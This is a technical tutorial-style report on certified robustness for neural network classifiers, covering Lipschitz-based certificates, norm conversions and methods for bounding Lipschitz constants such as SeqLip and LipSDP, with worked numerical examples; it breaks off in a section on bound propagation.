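# Certified robustness for neural networks: Lipschitz bounds and extreme-value estimates

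## What a robustness certificate claims and how a Lipschitz constant gives one

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change smaller than a stated size to one particular input will alter a machine-learning model's answer. Most work on certificates concerns neural networks that classify images, and it grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly altered in order to change the model's answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on certified networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues, recounts how Biggio and colleagues evaded support vector machines and neural networks in this way, and how Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers in 2013. The altered image often looks identical to the original. Such changes rarely occur by chance, but they are easy to compute.

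Researchers first built defences and tested them against the attacks known at the time, but many of these defences later failed. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, note that Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, one of the best-known early defences, and that Athalye and colleagues found many of the defences accepted at one 2018 conference inadequate soon after their acceptance. Surviving known attacks does not show that a defence will survive a new one. A certificate covers every change below the stated size, whatever its cause, including attacks not yet invented and, as Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, plain noise or a failing sensor.

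### Measuring the change

The size of a change to an image is measured with a norm. The model receives an image as a list of $d$ numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker adds a second list $\delta$ of the same length, and the norm reduces $\delta$ to a single number. The Euclidean or $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. Changing one entry by 0.1 gives a size of 0.1 in both norms, but changing a hundred entries by 0.1 each gives 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$ and 1.0 in $\ell_2$, so a radius is meaningful only if its norm is stated. Both norms belong to the family $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, with $\ell_\infty$ as the limiting case. The $\ell_1$ norm, which is the sum of the absolute values, is also common.

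A classifier $f$ computes a score $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ for each of $K$ classes and answers with the class $c$ that scores highest. The minimal adversarial perturbation at an input $x$ is the smallest change that alters this answer:

$$r^*(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad f_j(x+\delta) \ge f_c(x+\delta) \text{ for some } j \neq c.$$

Hein and Andriushchenko write the problem in this form and, where it matters, also require the altered image to be a valid image. For a neural network the problem is typically non-convex, so a search can settle on a change that is the smallest nearby but not the smallest overall. In their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) call the same quantity the input margin. In this report, "margin" on its own always means the score of the predicted class minus the highest score among the other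 classes.

### A lower bound, an upper bound and an estimate

If an attack algorithm finds an adversarial example at distance 0.05, then $r^*$ is at most 0.05. An attack therefore gives an upper bound on $r^*$, but $r^*$ may be far lower, since the algorithm may have missed a closer example. A certificate, or certified radius, is a proven lower bound on $r^*$.

```
0 ------ certificate ------- r* ------- attack ------> size of the change
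         proof that r*      true        example showing
         is no smaller      value       r* is no larger

         <------- an estimate may fall anywhere ------->
```

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed CLEVER, a statistical score that estimates the certified radius by fitting an extreme-value distribution to sampled gradient norms. The score is meant to be below $r^*$, but the method does not guarantee that it is.

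In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined a small network from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For one test input, their program found an adversarial example within $\ell_\infty$ distance 0.05 and proved that none exists within 0.025. The distance to the nearest adversarial example therefore lies between these two bounds. Finding the example took 24 seconds, and proving that there is none within 0.025 took 609 seconds.

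A certifier is sound if it never issues a radius larger than $r^*$. Looseness is a less serious fault than unsoundness, but it can be just as damaging in practice, because a certifier that always returns zero is sound but useless.

### Robust, certifiable, correct

A model is robust at an input if small changes to the input don't change the model's answer. It is certifiable if someone can prove this by computation on the model itself. Brau and colleagues argue that neither property implies the other. Heavy data augmentation during training might make a network very hard to fool without providing any way to prove it. A linear classifier, by contrast, has a closed formula for the distance from any input to its decision boundary, so every input gets an exact certificate, but those certificates cover only tiny changes if the margins are small.

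A certified answer can still be wrong. If the model mistakes a cat for a dog, a certificate at that image guarantees that the model keeps answering "dog" throughout the neighbourhood. Checking correctness requires the true label, which is available for a test set but not when the model is in use. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius. This share is a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy, and the share that the model still classifies correctly under attack is an upper bound.

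*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for two networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255. The paper's own large network classified 72.16% of unaltered test images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 58.26%, and its accuracy under the stronger of two gradient-based attacks was 64.12%, so its robust accuracy lies between those two figures. An older network by Qian and Wegman scored 79.15% on unaltered images and 72.07% under the same attack, but its certified accuracy was only 44.46%. It may well be the more robust of the two, even though much less can be proved about it. Its designers had built it to withstand attacks rather than to earn certificates.

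### Verification and its cost

A verifier takes a model, an input and a proposed radius $\varepsilon$, and tries to establish that no change to the input of size up to $\varepsilon$ alters the model's answer. A certifier takes only the model and the input, and returns a radius for which this holds. A verifier can be used as a certifier by calling it repeatedly and halving the interval of candidate radii each time, which is how Katz and colleagues proposed to narrow down the value in the aircraft example. A verifier is complete if it produces a counterexample whenever one exists, so it always gives a definite answer. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown", even when the model is robust.

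Complete verification requires a lot of computation because of the ReLU, the most common nonlinear unit. A ReLU passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero, so it has two states. Once the states are fixed, the whole network is linear and the question becomes a linear program, but $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ combinations, which is about $10^{90}$ for the 300 units of the aircraft network. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether some input in a permitted region leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete, so no efficient general method should be expected. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a hard problem about satisfying many three-way "or" clauses at once, into a network. A clause with literals $q_1, q_2, q_3$ becomes the unit $1 - \max(0, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$, which equals 1 if any literal is 1 and 0 if all are 0, and a final unit adds up the clauses to check that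 every one holds. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in this argument, including a missing bound on how many digits the guessed input might need. They repaired it and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. Their repair guesses the states of the ReLUs instead of the input, which shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs, since the problem takes only polynomial time when that number is bounded.

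Approximating the minimal perturbation is also hard in the worst case. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound on the minimal $\ell_1$ perturbation within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the true value, where $n$ is the number of neurons. These results concern worst-case networks, and the networks people train can be easier. On small trained networks, the same paper's certified bounds were within a factor of two to three of the exact values from Reluplex and took less than 1/10,000 of the time to compute, although nothing guaranteed in advance that they would be this close.

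A certificate from a Lipschitz constant involves the same trade-off, but a more extreme one. Once the constant is available, computing the certificate takes one run of the network.

### The Lipschitz constant and the dual norm

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest $L$ such that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input:

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\| \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

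An engineer would call the Lipschitz constant the worst-case gain. For a linear layer $Wx + b$ in Euclidean distance, it is the largest singular value of $W$, or spectral norm. For a ReLU it is 1. A network built so that its constant cannot exceed 1 is called a 1-Lipschitz network. These constants apply to the network's scores. The predicted class jumps at a boundary, so no classifier that ever changes its answer is Lipschitz, as Brau and colleagues note. If the network ends in a softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities, the analysis can stop just before it, because the softmax preserves the order of the classes.

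For a single differentiable score $h$, the constant is the size of its steepest gradient, and the only subtlety is which norm measures the gradient. Over a short step, $h$ changes by about $\nabla h \cdot \delta$, and Hölder's inequality bounds that product:

$$|\nabla h \cdot \delta| \le \|\nabla h\|_q\, \|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The $q$-norm is the dual of the $p$-norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ are duals of each other. If the gradient is $(3, 4)$, an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1 does best by moving along the gradient and gains $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 can move both coordinates by 0.1 and gains $0.1 \times (3 + 4) = 0.7$. The effect of $\ell_\infty$ changes therefore depends on the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm, which can be much larger than its $\ell_2$ norm in high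 dimension.

ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient does not exist. In the CLEVER paper, Weng and colleagues replace the gradient with one-sided directional derivatives, and the same bounds hold.

### From margin to radius

Fix an input $x$ with predicted class $c$ and pick one rival class $j$. Consider the difference between their scores, $g_j = f_c - f_j$. At $x$ this difference is positive, and $j$ can draw level with $c$ only where it falls to zero. Let $L_j$ be the Lipschitz constant of $g_j$, called the cross-Lipschitz constant because it belongs to a difference between two scores. By the definition of a Lipschitz constant, a change $\delta$ cannot pull the difference down by more than $L_j \|\delta\|_p$:

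$$g_j(x + \delta) \ge g_j(x) - L_j \|\delta\|_p.$$

The right-hand side stays positive as long as $\|\delta\|_p < g_j(x)/L_j$. The same reasoning applies to every rival, so the answer is safe up to the smallest of these ratios:

$$r(x) = \min_{j \ne c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{L_j}.$$

Weng and colleagues illustrate the proof with a cone formed by the lines of slope $\pm L_j$ through the point $(x, g_j(x))$. The graph of $g_j$ must stay between these lines, so it cannot reach zero before the lower line does. A class with a much lower score than the runner-up can set the minimum if its difference from $c$ is steep enough.

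Often nobody has the constant of each difference, only a constant $L$ for the whole vector of scores. In $\ell_2$ the radius then becomes

$$r(x) = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\, L}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ arises because an input change can lower the winning score and raise a rival's at the same time. Suppose an input change of size $\varepsilon$ changes the winning score by $a$ and the rival's by $b$. The vector of scores moves by at most $L\varepsilon$ in Euclidean length, so $a^2 + b^2 \le (L\varepsilon)^2$. The margin shrinks by $b - a$, which is largest when the winning score falls by $L\varepsilon/\sqrt{2}$ and the rival's rises by the same amount. The margin then shrinks by $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this result for the Euclidean norm. When inputs and scores are both measured in an $\ell_p$ norm, Brau and colleagues give the divisor as $2^{1/q} L$, where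 $1/p + 1/q = 1$. This is $L$ for $\ell_1$, $\sqrt{2}L$ for $\ell_2$ and $2L$ for $\ell_\infty$. According to *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), the resulting radius is the best possible if one knows only the network's Lipschitz property.

Usually we know more about a network than its overall Lipschitz constant. If the last layer is linear, with one row of weights $w_i$ for each class, Tsuzuku and colleagues bound each cross-Lipschitz constant by $L_{\text{sub}} \|w_c - w_j\|_2$, where $L_{\text{sub}}$ bounds the constant of everything before that layer. Two classes with similar weight rows then get a small divisor, which is appropriate because their scores mostly rise and fall together. The Qian and Wegman network instead computes each class score with a separate 1-Lipschitz network. Nothing prevents one score from falling by $\varepsilon$ while another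 rises by $\varepsilon$, so the margin must exceed $2\varepsilon$ instead of $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$. This design accounts for part of that network's low certified accuracy.

### The local version

A constant that holds over the whole input space is a blunt tool. An ideal classifier, Hein and Andriushchenko argue, is nearly flat over large regions and steep only where classes meet. Its global constant depends on the steep parts alone, even for an input that sits deep in a flat region. Their theorem therefore uses a local Lipschitz constant, which is the same quantity taken only over a ball around one input. Write $B_p(x, R)$ for the ball of radius $R$ around $x$, and $g_j = f_c - f_j$ as before. The local constant of that difference is its steepest gradient inside the ball:

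$$L_j(R) = \max_{y \in B_p(x,R)} \|\nabla g_j(y)\|_q.$$

The certified radius is then

$$\alpha = \max_{R > 0} \, \min \left( \min_{j \ne c} \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j(R)}, \; R \right).$$

The change in $f_c - f_j$ is the integral of its gradient along the straight line from $x$ to $x + \delta$, and the proof bounds it by applying Hölder's inequality at each point of the line. The final $R$ in the formula is necessary because the bound on the gradient holds only inside the ball, so the theorem does not cover perturbations that leave it.

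If the margin is 0.5 and the gradient norm never exceeds 1 within a ball of radius 0.3, the ratio of the margin to the gradient bound is 0.5. The certificate is only 0.3, because the function might be steeper outside the ball. If we enlarge the ball to radius 0.6 and the largest gradient norm rises to 1.25, the ratio drops to 0.4. This is within the ball, so the certificate improves to 0.4. Enlarging the ball raises the cap on the certificate but never raises the ratio, so the best radius is the one that equals the ratio.

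The maximum that defines $L_j(R)$ is difficult to replace with a computable bound, because the replacement must be a true upper bound on the gradient norm over the ball, and evaluating the gradient at many points gives only a lower bound. Hein and Andriushchenko derived such upper bounds for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, and warned that the computation required grows rapidly with depth. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global bounds, which makes the corresponding ratios up to eight times larger.

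### A worked example

If the two highest scores of a 1-Lipschitz network in $\ell_2$ at some image are 0.9 and 0.4, the margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is $0.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.354$. Papers on CIFAR-10 commonly state their test radii in units of 1/255, which is one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

| Test radius | As a decimal | Certificate of 0.354 |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.141 | passes |
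| 72/255 | 0.282 | passes |
| 108/255 | 0.424 | fails |

If 0.9 belongs to the correct class, the image counts towards certified robust accuracy at the first two radii. The proof does not reach the third radius, where an adversarial example may or may not exist. Certifying the image there would require a margin of about 0.6. With a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each class, the certified radius would have been $0.5/2 = 0.25$, and the image would already have failed at 72/255.

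An $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255 is small. It allows an attacker to change one colour value of one pixel by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 of a step each.

### Converting between norms

That last calculation is a case of a general rule. For any change to an input with $d$ numbers,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\; \|\delta\|_\infty.$$

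The right-hand inequality becomes an equality when every entry has the same size, so an $\ell_2$ certificate of radius $r$ guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only $r/\sqrt{d}$. Images from ImageNet, a standard large collection of photographs, usually reach a network as 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, so $d = 150{,}528$ and $\sqrt{d} \approx 388$. An $\ell_2$ radius of 1 converts to an $\ell_\infty$ radius of about 0.0026, or 0.66/255. This is less than one brightness step, so the converted guarantee covers no change to an 8-bit image. The original $\ell_2$ guarantee still covers many changes, including any that moves up to about 65,000 of the values by one step each, but it guarantees little against an attacker who can change every value at once. An $\ell_2$ certificate would need a radius of about 12 to cover a shift of 8/255 in every value.

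In the other direction, an $\ell_\infty$ certificate of radius $\varepsilon$ is also an $\ell_2$ certificate of radius $\varepsilon$, because no entry of a perturbation can exceed the perturbation's Euclidean length. But a radius of 8/255, which is respectable in $\ell_\infty$, is negligible in $\ell_2$ on a large image. Both conversions are worst cases, so a direct analysis in the norm of interest may well prove a larger radius.

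### When the certificate is exact, and why the margin is not enough

Hein and Andriushchenko show that their bound is exact for linear classifiers. With scores $f_j(x) = w_j \cdot x$, each difference $f_c - f_j$ has the same gradient everywhere, so the bound equals the size of the true minimal perturbation, which is the smallest value of $(w_c - w_j)\cdot x \,/\, \|w_c - w_j\|_q$ over the rival classes.

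Some nonlinear classifiers share this property. Consider two classes and a single score $F$, the difference between their scores, which is zero on the decision boundary. If $F$ is 1-Lipschitz, then $|F(x)|$ cannot exceed the distance from $x$ to the boundary, because $F$ changes by $|F(x)|$ between $x$ and the nearest boundary point and can change by at most the distance between them. The two are equal if $F$ changes at the maximum rate along the whole straight path to that point, and $|F(x)|$ is smaller if $F$ is flatter anywhere along it. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, whose designers aim for a gradient of length exactly 1, so that the score is the distance to the boundary, with a sign to mark the side. For such a classifier, the certified radius equals the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

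An ordinary network's margin does not by itself show how robust an answer is. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 makes every margin 100 times larger but leaves its answers and adversarial examples unchanged. The Lipschitz constant also grows by a factor of 100, so the ratio of margin to constant stays the same. A high softmax probability is no better as evidence, since networks often give adversarial examples wrong answers with high confidence. A small Lipschitz constant is not enough on its own either. A network that gives every image the same scores has a constant of zero, and no perturbation changes its output, but it cannot tell classes apart.

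So the certificate depends on a trustworthy value for $L$, and training does not supply one. Every feed-forward network made from standard layers, attention aside, has a finite constant, but finding an upper bound on it takes separate work. The method that takes the least computation, multiplying the constants of the individual layers, tends to give a bound that is far too large. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a network without regard for its constant and computed a bound about 40 times their estimate of the true global constant. Using the local constant instead of the global one would have gained a further 13%, and the remaining gap to the smallest perturbation their attack could find was a factor of 1.8. These ratios are rough because they rest on sampled gradients and a particular attack, but nearly all of the looseness came from the bound on $L$.

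## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a trained network

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the 40-fold gap using the bound on $L$ that needs the least computation. Tighter bounds need more. A global bound takes one computation for all images, while a local bound takes a new one for each image.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to follow by hand:

$$g(x) = \text{ReLU}(3x_1) + 3\,\text{ReLU}(x_2) - 1.$$

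Let $g$ be the difference between two class scores, so that the predicted class changes where $g$ reaches zero. At $x = (1, -2)$ the first ReLU outputs 3, the second outputs 0, and $g = 2$. Lowering $x_1$ to $1/3$ brings $g$ to zero. Changing $x_2$ can only raise $g$, so the minimal adversarial perturbation in $\ell_2$ is $2/3 \approx 0.667$. Any upper bound $L$ on the Lipschitz constant of $g$ certifies a radius of $2/L$. If $L$ holds only within a ball around $x$, the certified radius is capped at the radius of that ball.

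### The product of spectral norms

If one function stretches distances by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. For a network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_K$ and ReLUs in between, this gives

$$L \le \|W_K\|_2 \cdots \|W_2\|_2\, \|W_1\|_2.$$

The biases drop out, because adding the same constant to two points leaves their difference unchanged. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first description of this bound. Their algorithm, AutoLip, extends it to any network that software can differentiate automatically, by working through the operations in order and bounding each one from the bounds on its inputs. For example, a residual block, which adds its input back to its output as $x + h(x)$, gets the bound $1 + L_h$. Activation functions other than the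 ReLU need their own constants. Luo and colleagues correct the published value for the sigmoid from 1 to 1/4. The old value still gives a valid bound, but each sigmoid layer makes that bound four times larger than it would be with the corrected value.

Power iteration finds the spectral norm of a layer. It starts with a random vector $v$, then repeatedly replaces $v$ with $W^\top W v$ and rescales it to length 1. Each round turns $v$ further towards the directions that $W$ stretches most, so $\|Wv\|_2$ approaches the spectral norm. For the first layer of the example, starting from a vector with two equal coordinates, the successive values are 2.236, 2.984 and 2.9998. These approach the true value of 3 from below, so stopping early gives a value slightly below the spectral norm, which is too small to use in a proof.

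A convolutional layer slides one small filter across the whole image, and its matrix $W$ is usually too large to write out. Scaman and Virmaux avoid writing it out by noting that $W^\top W v$ is the gradient at $v$ of $\tfrac12\|f(v) - f(0)\|_2^2$, where $f$ is the layer. The software that trains the network can compute this gradient directly. In $\ell_\infty$ no iteration is necessary, because a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of $W$.

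In the example, the first layer has norm 3 and the second, the row $(1, 3)$, has norm $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. Their product, 9.49, certifies a radius of 0.211, which is less than a third of the true distance.

### Why the product is too large

The exact global Lipschitz constant of $g$ is $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.24$, the length of its gradient $(3, 3)$ where both ReLUs are active. This constant certifies a radius of 0.471. The product is more than twice as large because it multiplies the worst cases of the two layers, which occur in different directions. The first layer stretches changes in $x_1$ by 3 and changes in $x_2$ by 1. The second layer multiplies the first hidden unit by 1 and the second by 3. The total gain for each input is therefore 3. The product would be exact only if the second layer responded most to the direction that the first layer stretches most.

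The rest of the gap comes from the ReLUs. Within distance 1 of the point $(1, -2)$, $x_2$ stays between $-3$ and $-1$, so the second ReLU is off and the gradient is $(3, 0)$. The local constant on that ball is therefore 3, which certifies a radius of 0.667, the true distance. No global bound can certify that radius for $g$, because both ReLUs are active elsewhere.

In a deep network the misalignment recurs at every pair of neighbouring layers, and the errors multiply. In the example, which has a single ReLU layer, the product is 2.24 times too large. With the same error at each of nine ReLU layers, it would be about 1,400 times too large. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites published cases in which the product was too large by factors of about 100 to more than $10^{20}$. For AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, Scaman and Virmaux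 computed a product of $3.62 \times 10^7$. On inputs scaled from 0 to 1, a margin of 10 would then certify a radius of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 20,000 times smaller than one brightness step in one colour value of one pixel.

### SeqLip, and why nobody computes the exact constant of a large network

The slope of a ReLU is always between 0 and 1. Instead of giving up all information about the ReLUs, one can search for the worst slopes. The constant of the whole network is at most

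$$\max_{\sigma} \left\| W_K\, \text{diag}(\sigma_{K-1})\, W_{K-1} \cdots \text{diag}(\sigma_1)\, W_1 \right\|_2,$$

where every entry of every $\sigma_i$ ranges over $[0, 1]$. This search is far too large for a real network. SeqLip, the second algorithm of Scaman and Virmaux, breaks it into one search per ReLU layer. It writes each matrix in its singular value decomposition, $W_i = U_i \Sigma_i V_i^\top$, and shares the singular values of each middle layer equally between the ReLUs before it and the ReLUs after it:

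$$L \le \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \max_{\sigma_i} \left\| \tilde\Sigma_{i+1} V_{i+1}^\top\, \text{diag}(\sigma_i)\, U_i \tilde\Sigma_i \right\|_2.$$

Here $\tilde\Sigma_i$ is the square root of $\Sigma_i$ for the middle layers and $\Sigma_i$ itself for the first and last. The example has only one ReLU layer, so nothing needs splitting and SeqLip returns 4.24, the exact global constant.

In an idealised case, this could tighten the bound for a network of five linear layers by a factor of almost 100. Suppose each layer has one dominant direction, and the direction $u$ in which the strongest signal leaves one layer is random relative to the direction $v$ to which the next layer responds. The ReLUs can switch off the coordinates where $u_i v_i$ is negative, and in high dimension the remaining products add up to $1/\pi$. Each of the four ReLU layers between the linear layers would then shrink the bound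 by a factor of about $\pi$.

The gain is much smaller for trained networks. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with 20 units per layer on a synthetic function of two inputs. With two inputs, a grid search over a network's gradient comes close to its exact Lipschitz constant.

| Linear layers | Layer product | SeqLip | Grid search | Product divided by grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
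| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The true constant grows by less than a factor of three from the shallowest network to the deepest, so almost all of the growth in the product comes from the bound getting looser. At ten layers, SeqLip's bound is lower than the product by a factor of eight but still 144 times the true constant. On a ten-layer convolutional network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, SeqLip's bound was lower than the product by a factor of 5.4.

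Trying every combination of slopes takes too long for layers with more than about 20 units, so Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent instead. On large layers, they also keep only the 200 largest singular values. Gradient ascent can stop short of the maximum, and discarding singular values can lower the norm, so the result is only an estimate of an upper bound, although it came within 1% wherever they could check it. Their figure of $5.45 \times 10^6$ for AlexNet is such an estimate, so it cannot support a certificate, and it is also too large to be useful.

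The same paper proves that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. If a network just sums its ReLUs, $\sum_i \text{ReLU}(m_i \cdot x)$, its gradient at any point is the sum of the vectors $m_i$ whose ReLUs are active there. Finding the steepest slope then means choosing the subset of vectors with the longest sum, which is a known hard problem. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) reduces MAX-2SAT, the problem of satisfying as many two-way "or" clauses as possible, to computing the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with a single scalar input. The difficulty there comes from depth, because with one input and one hidden layer, $n$ ReLUs give at most $n + 1$ straight pieces and the constant is easy to find. The paper then embeds the network in a quadratic program with one parameter and proves that even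 approximating that program's Lipschitz constant closely is hard.

### Rescaling and semidefinite programs

Part of the looseness comes from the arbitrary scaling of the weights. For any positive $\lambda$, $\text{ReLU}(\lambda y) = \lambda\,\text{ReLU}(y)$, so a factor can move from the weights before a ReLU to the weights after it without changing the network's output. The example can be rewritten as $3\,\text{ReLU}(x_1) + 3\,\text{ReLU}(x_2) - 1$. The first layer then has norm 1 and the second has norm $\sqrt{18}$, so their product is 4.24, which is the exact Lipschitz constant. Moving the factor the other way in the first term alone, to $0.001\,\text{ReLU}(3000x_1)$, raises the product to about 9,000.

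Kuang and colleagues tested this on a three-layer ReLU network of width 100, trained on MNIST. The plain product was 26.78. Searching for the best rescaling reduced it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, while a semidefinite program reached 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Rescaling alone achieved more than half of the semidefinite program's improvement in about a tenth of the time.

LipSDP is the best-known method based on semidefinite programming. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced it for fully connected networks. Take two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. Let $\Delta y_i$ be the resulting change in the value that enters ReLU number $i$, and $\Delta z_i$ the change in the value that leaves it. Because the slope is between 0 and 1, $\Delta z_i$ lies between 0 and $\Delta y_i$, and therefore

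$$\Delta z_i\,(\Delta y_i - \Delta z_i) \ge 0.$$

LipSDP looks for weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and the smallest $\gamma$ such that, for every $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$,

$$\|\Delta x\|_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\|\Delta g\|_2^2 - 2\sum_i \lambda_i\, \Delta z_i(\Delta y_i - \Delta z_i) \ge 0.$$

For a real pair of inputs the sum is never negative, so $\|\Delta g\|_2^2 \le \gamma\|\Delta x\|_2^2$ and the Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt\gamma$.

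In the example, write $\Delta x = (a, b)$ and $\Delta z = (p, q)$. Then $\Delta y = (3a, b)$ and $\Delta g = p + 3q$. With $\lambda = (1/9, 1)$ and $\gamma = 18$, the left-hand side becomes

$$\left(a - \tfrac{p}{3}\right)^2 + (b - q)^2 + \tfrac{1}{18}(p - 3q)^2.$$

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.24$ is a proven bound.

In general, the left-hand side is a quadratic expression, and such an expression is never negative exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. Optimising under this kind of condition is called semidefinite programming, and solvers do it in polynomial time. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) writes the program for $l$ hidden layers as minimising $\gamma$ subject to

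$$\begin{bmatrix} I & -W_1^\top\Lambda_1 & & & \\ -\Lambda_1 W_1 & 2\Lambda_1 & \ddots & & \\ & \ddots & \ddots & -W_l^\top\Lambda_l & \\ & & -\Lambda_l W_l & 2\Lambda_l & -W_{l+1}^\top \\ & & & -W_{l+1} & \gamma I \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0,$$

where each $\Lambda_k$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the multipliers $\lambda_i$ of one layer. A cheaper variant uses a single multiplier per layer. It cannot compensate for badly scaled units, and on the example it returns 6.44 instead of 4.24. The original paper also allowed matrices $\Lambda_k$ that are not diagonal, in the hope of tighter bounds, but other researchers found counterexamples. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) keeps the multipliers diagonal for this reason, and anyone who wants a sound certificate should do the same.

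Even the sound version can be very loose, because it uses only the range of the slopes and ignores the biases. Kuang and colleagues give the example $y = \text{ReLU}(1000x)$ followed by $z = \text{ReLU}(-1000y)$. Since $y$ is never negative, the output is always zero and the true constant is 0. But the identity function's slope is also within the allowed range, and replacing both ReLUs with it gives a network whose constant is $10^6$, so no sound method that uses only the slope range can return a smaller bound. Biases also affect the constant, because they determine whether the ReLUs of a layer switch on in the same region or in different ones. Kuang and colleagues construct networks with $d$ hidden units whose constant ranges from 0 to the order of $d$ when only the biases change.

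In *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020) address this weakness by describing the derivative of each ReLU with polynomial constraints. If $s$ is the derivative and $y$ is the input to the ReLU, then $s(s-1) = 0$ forces $s$ to be 0 or 1, and $(s - \tfrac12)\,y \ge 0$ forces it to be 1 when $y$ is positive and 0 when $y$ is negative. They relax the resulting problem into a hierarchy of semidefinite programs that bound both global and local Lipschitz constants. In some of their tests, this method gave better bounds in less time than the leading method based on linear programming.

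### Making the semidefinite program larger

The matrix in LipSDP has one row for every input, hidden unit and output, and the solver must handle all of them at once. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) describes a workaround that cuts the network into shorter pieces, bounds each piece and multiplies the bounds. Each cut brings back some of the looseness of the product bound.

The matrix is mostly zeros, however, because only neighbouring layers interact. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this pattern to replace the one large condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones. This loses no accuracy, and the saving in computation grows with depth. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) goes further by solving for one layer at a time and passing a matrix from each layer to the next. Its two algorithms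 ran much faster than earlier ones and gave comparable bounds, but they have to unroll every convolution into a large ordinary matrix. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) avoids this by treating the network as a system that evolves over time, with one step per layer, and describing convolutions by the equations engineers use for filters. Pauli and colleagues applied the method to networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

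The follow-up *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), also by Xu and Sivaranjani, extends the layer-by-layer method to local constants. It uses the fact that many units have a narrower range of slopes than $[0, 1]$ near a given input. Of its three versions, the most accurate chooses a separate multiplier for each unit, a faster one chooses a single multiplier per layer, and the fastest replaces the optimisation with a closed formula.

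None of this work has solved the scaling problem. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* found that no earlier speed-up worked well for networks that are both deep and wide. A year later, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* still described the whole LipSDP family as much less scalable than the product of norms.

### Local bounds from the range of each unit

Bound propagation can give local bounds without a semidefinite program. It starts with the ball around the input and computes an interval for every unit, layer by layer. A ReLU whose interval lies below zero is off throughout the ball, one whose interval lies above zero is on throughout, and the rest may be on or off.

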